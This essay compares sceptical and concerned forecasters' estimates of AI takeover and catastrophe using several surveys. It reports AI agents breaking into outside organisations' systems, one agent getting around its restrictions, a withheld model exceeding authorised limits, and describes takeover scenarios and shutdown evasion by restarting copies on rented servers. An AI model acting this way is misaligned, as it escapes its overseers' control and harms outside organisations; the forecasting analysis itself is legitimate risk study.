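Sceptics and concerned participants largely agreed about how capable AI would become by 2100, but disagreed about when it would hold power over people. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by then AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The median dates by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2450 for sceptics and 2045 for concerned participants. The question defined this as AI having at least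 as much power over people as people have over other species. Sceptics therefore expected people to hold power for several centuries after AI surpassed them at nearly all mental work. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same distinction between capability and power. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many tasks would still require people.

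### Takeovers that the definition leaves out

The median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, so even this group expected humanity to avoid one. But the organisers' definition leaves out most futures in which an AI takes control and lets people live. A critic who shared much of the group's worry listed several. AI might kill billions in a violent takeover, then leave millions of survivors a tiny share of its resources. It might gain control of one country and expand through trade and diplomacy without killing on a large scale. Or it might earn legal rights and gradually come to own nearly everything. These outcomes would probably not meet the definition, because the population would stay above a million and the economy would more likely grow than collapse. He thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he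 expected from AI takeover.

The organisers wanted a broader definition but could not define permanent dystopia clearly enough to use, and the worried experts advising them thought extinction and collapse would cover enough. The concerned participants apparently did not share the critic's breakdown. If they had, their 20% forecast for extinction or collapse would imply about 80% for the wider set of catastrophes. They also gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%. The sceptics' figure is eight times their forecast for existential catastrophe, so part of their optimism rests on how hard it is to kill everyone. But the two groups' forecasts still differ by a factor of 32, so they disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

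Neither question covers a future in which everyone is comfortable but nobody has any say. The 30% and 40% forecasts for the next thousand years also exclude it, because people in such a future might rate their lives highly. The 2045 date comes closest to measuring this outcome. The medians suggest that the typical concerned participant expected people to be alive in 2100 but to have lost their position as the main force in the world decades earlier, while the typical sceptic expected people to be alive and still in charge. On that reading, the groups agree that people stay alive on the likely path but disagree about whether they stay in control.

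AI could displace humans without anything going wrong, which weakens the reading. People might choose to follow AI advisers that serve them well, or slowly merge with machines. Some participants who gave an early date may have been picturing a future they would welcome.

### How fast AI improves

Forecasters who expect very capable AI soon tend to be more worried, so the main disagreement may be about how fast AI will progress. In Wave 9 of its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute described two possible worlds in 2030. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts then estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe.

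| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. But the table shows that much of their disagreement remains when everyone assumes the same speed. The median expert's risk estimate is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI kills most of humanity, and the concerned participants' estimate was 32 times as high. The comparison is rough because the two studies surveyed different people and asked about different death tolls, but speed probably explains less than half of the gap.

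The experts also disagree with MIRI about when the danger comes. In the rapid scenario, they place about half of the century's risk after 2050, at least two decades after AI has caught up with the best humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to get one try, with the first system strong enough to defeat us. The median expert's figures look more like a long coexistence with very capable AI, with a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards.

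In 2025, METR ran a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute that separated how fast AI improves from how that improvement affects the world. They asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting to estimate the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, so that a two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018.

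The survey measured progress in *effective compute*, which is how many times more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model with older methods. If they double their computing power and also find a method that needs half as much, effective compute grows fourfold. The median expert gave the threefold speed-up a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

Next, the forecasters assumed that AI could outperform human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. This is one of the rare questions whose answer would lead sceptical forecasters to agree with the other side. A very high score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, would not have the same effect, because many participants already expected AI to achieve that score by 2027.

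The two groups still disagreed widely about what would happen next. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The median expert gave each event more than an 18% chance, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. When asked to assume a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up, both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, so the gap in percentage points grew. For example, tripling forecasts of 18% and 0.5% gives 54% and 1.5%.

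Experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI. They thought that physical and technical obstacles would slow its effects and that people would step in. METR treats the results as only suggestive, because the groups were tiny and some answers to the same question differed by several orders of magnitude. But the results fit those from 2023. In both studies, sceptics could imagine AI becoming very good at research or office work, but doubted that this would quickly give it power over the physical world.

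By 2030 it should be clear whether AI can carry out month-long research projects better than people. If it can, sceptics should expect faster progress, but their estimates of harm would probably not change much until they saw effects outside the laboratory, such as an unprecedented jump in energy use. Worried forecasters' belief that acceleration leads quickly to upheaval would look much weaker if AI research ran at three times its old speed for several years while energy use and daily life changed little.

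### Whether warnings come in time

Carlsmith gave people a 60% chance of stopping AI systems that had already done enormous damage, while Soares thinks that would be too late. The 2023 participants divided along similar lines. Sceptics expected developers and governments to add protections as problems appeared, and one thought AI experts underestimated how many guardrails there would be. Concerned participants expected competition to push companies forward even if they had not solved the safety problems.

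It is hard to judge whether an AI disaster should raise or lower a forecast of existential catastrophe. When concerned participants were asked quickly about two AI disasters with rising death tolls, their median estimate of the risk rose to 37%. On a similar question that people spent about an hour answering, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point. The wording may have differed, and the answers come from very few people. One explanation for the reversal is that two deadly disasters would both show that AI is dangerous and frighten governments into acting, and a forecaster who thinks for ten minutes may notice only the danger.

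Events in 2026 offer a partial test. AI agents being tested at two leading developers broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Both companies then paused some training, and one, OpenAI, later withheld a new model it had planned to release. In September the American president and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

Sceptics can fairly claim these events as support. The break-ins did limited damage and killed nobody, yet companies in a fierce commercial race gave up training time and a product launch within weeks or months. Chief executives who had been competing to move faster publicly endorsed a slower pace. This is roughly what we would expect if small failures lead to protection before large ones occur. Governments also showed that they could act quickly. On 12 June the American government used export controls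 to suspend foreigners' access to two models Anthropic had already released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Concerned forecasters can point to the same record. OpenAI took days to establish that its own agents had carried out the July attack. In September, after OpenAI had resumed training, another agent got around its restrictions. Companies chose how long to pause, and no law obliges them to keep the accord. The export controls limited who could use a model but did not change how developers train the next one. A system much more capable than these agents might also hide its first attempt, so there would be no smaller incident to warn people in time to respond.

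The response was stronger than Soares's pessimism suggests, but pausing is easier when a company expects to resume soon. Nobody has yet had to choose between a long halt and losing the lead to a rival or another country. The response is also not evidence of how people would react to a disaster that killed thousands. Such a disaster may not come soon, since the Wave 9 experts' answers imply only about a 16% chance of even a much smaller one by 2031.

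Compulsory action would be better evidence than another voluntary pause. The median expert and the median superforecaster in Wave 9 gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. The June export controls did not count, because the models were already public. Panellists who expected restrictions to come late argued that voluntary restraint by companies replaces government action, which is a fair description of the September accord.

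A single restricted release would probably not change many minds, since even a legal duty to test models made no difference to either group's median in 2023. An enforced international halt of six months or more would have cut the median concerned participant's risk estimate from 25% to 9%. It would hardly have affected the sceptics, who were already at 0.1%, but two AI disasters with rising death tolls would have moved them to 1.3%. So a strong response would reassure the concerned group, while the sceptics would worry more if harm arrived despite the protections they expect.

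### What present models show about later ones

Evidence about how well developers have aligned today's models is mixed. Hubinger considers most of them fairly well aligned and the risk from them low, though he fears what will follow. The break-ins show that such models can pursue a goal in ways their developers never approved. The model that OpenAI withheld did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In these cases the models failed to do what people intended, but that does not amount to wanting to harm people.

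Both sides have reasons to treat this record as inconclusive. People who expect catastrophe are not reassured by good behaviour in systems too weak to resist correction. Sceptics reply that bad behaviour is easy to produce in a test and is weak evidence that a system would pursue power in the real world. In 2023 the organisers asked participants how likely it was that, by 2030, at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations in different fields would show AI models adopting goals, such as self-preservation, that help with almost any other aim. The median answer was 65% among concerned participants and 14% among sceptics. These demonstrations would not have changed the median estimate of the risk in either group. One concerned participant thought such behaviour was not very difficult to demonstrate.

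Evidence that AI could escape control in practice would matter more to the sceptics. If evaluators concluded by 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. One sceptic disagreed, arguing that a model might only just have these abilities and might never use them to hurt anyone, and that the discovery would lead people to strengthen their defences.

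The concerned participants disagreed on whether that discovery would be bad news. It would suggest that dangerous AI was coming sooner, but it would also mean that evaluators had caught the problem while people could still respond. Their median forecast stayed at 25%, and would fall slightly, to 22.8%, if evaluators found no such abilities by 2030.

The agents of 2026 demonstrated part of these abilities when they broke into outside systems, but that does not show that they could survive a determined attempt to remove them. How hard the third ability is also depends on how evaluators interpret it. An AI that rents servers from several companies and restarts whenever one copy goes down has evaded shutdown in a modest sense. Doing the same inside well-guarded private data centres would be much harder, and large models are harder to hide because they need specialised hardware. Evaluators would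 have to say which version they had tested before sceptics could reasonably change their minds.

An advance in theory would reassure concerned participants far more. Their median estimate would fall from 25% to 2% if experts they chose accepted a theoretical solution to alignment. It would fall to 8% if a language model never described violence, whatever anyone typed, and researchers could explain why it was reliable. Several participants said the explanation mattered most to them, because it would show that people had begun to understand how these models work. The median sceptic's estimate would not change in either case.

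Sceptics and concerned forecasters disagree because they count different things as evidence. Rosenberg and his co-authors found that sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics see society as more resilient, and that the groups differ over how well humanity can coordinate.

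Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project debated whether this difference should count against the concerned group. One suggested that its members rely on theory because they are predicting a break with the past. Sceptics can point to the historical record, but anyone who expects a break from it has to explain why. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that its argument is weak. That reply would be more convincing if good short-term forecasters were known to be better at judging long-run risk, but results so far from the 2022 tournament show no link between short-term accuracy and estimates of extinction risk.

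The two groups trust different authorities, which could make them disagree more by 2030. The organisers asked whether at least three of five alignment researchers, Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, would say by then that their probability of an AI catastrophe had halved. If neither Christiano nor Soares halved his estimate, the other three would all have to. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance, and her own estimate of catastrophe would have fallen to 6% if it happened. If it did not, her estimate would have risen to about 32%, while the sceptics' would have stayed the same.
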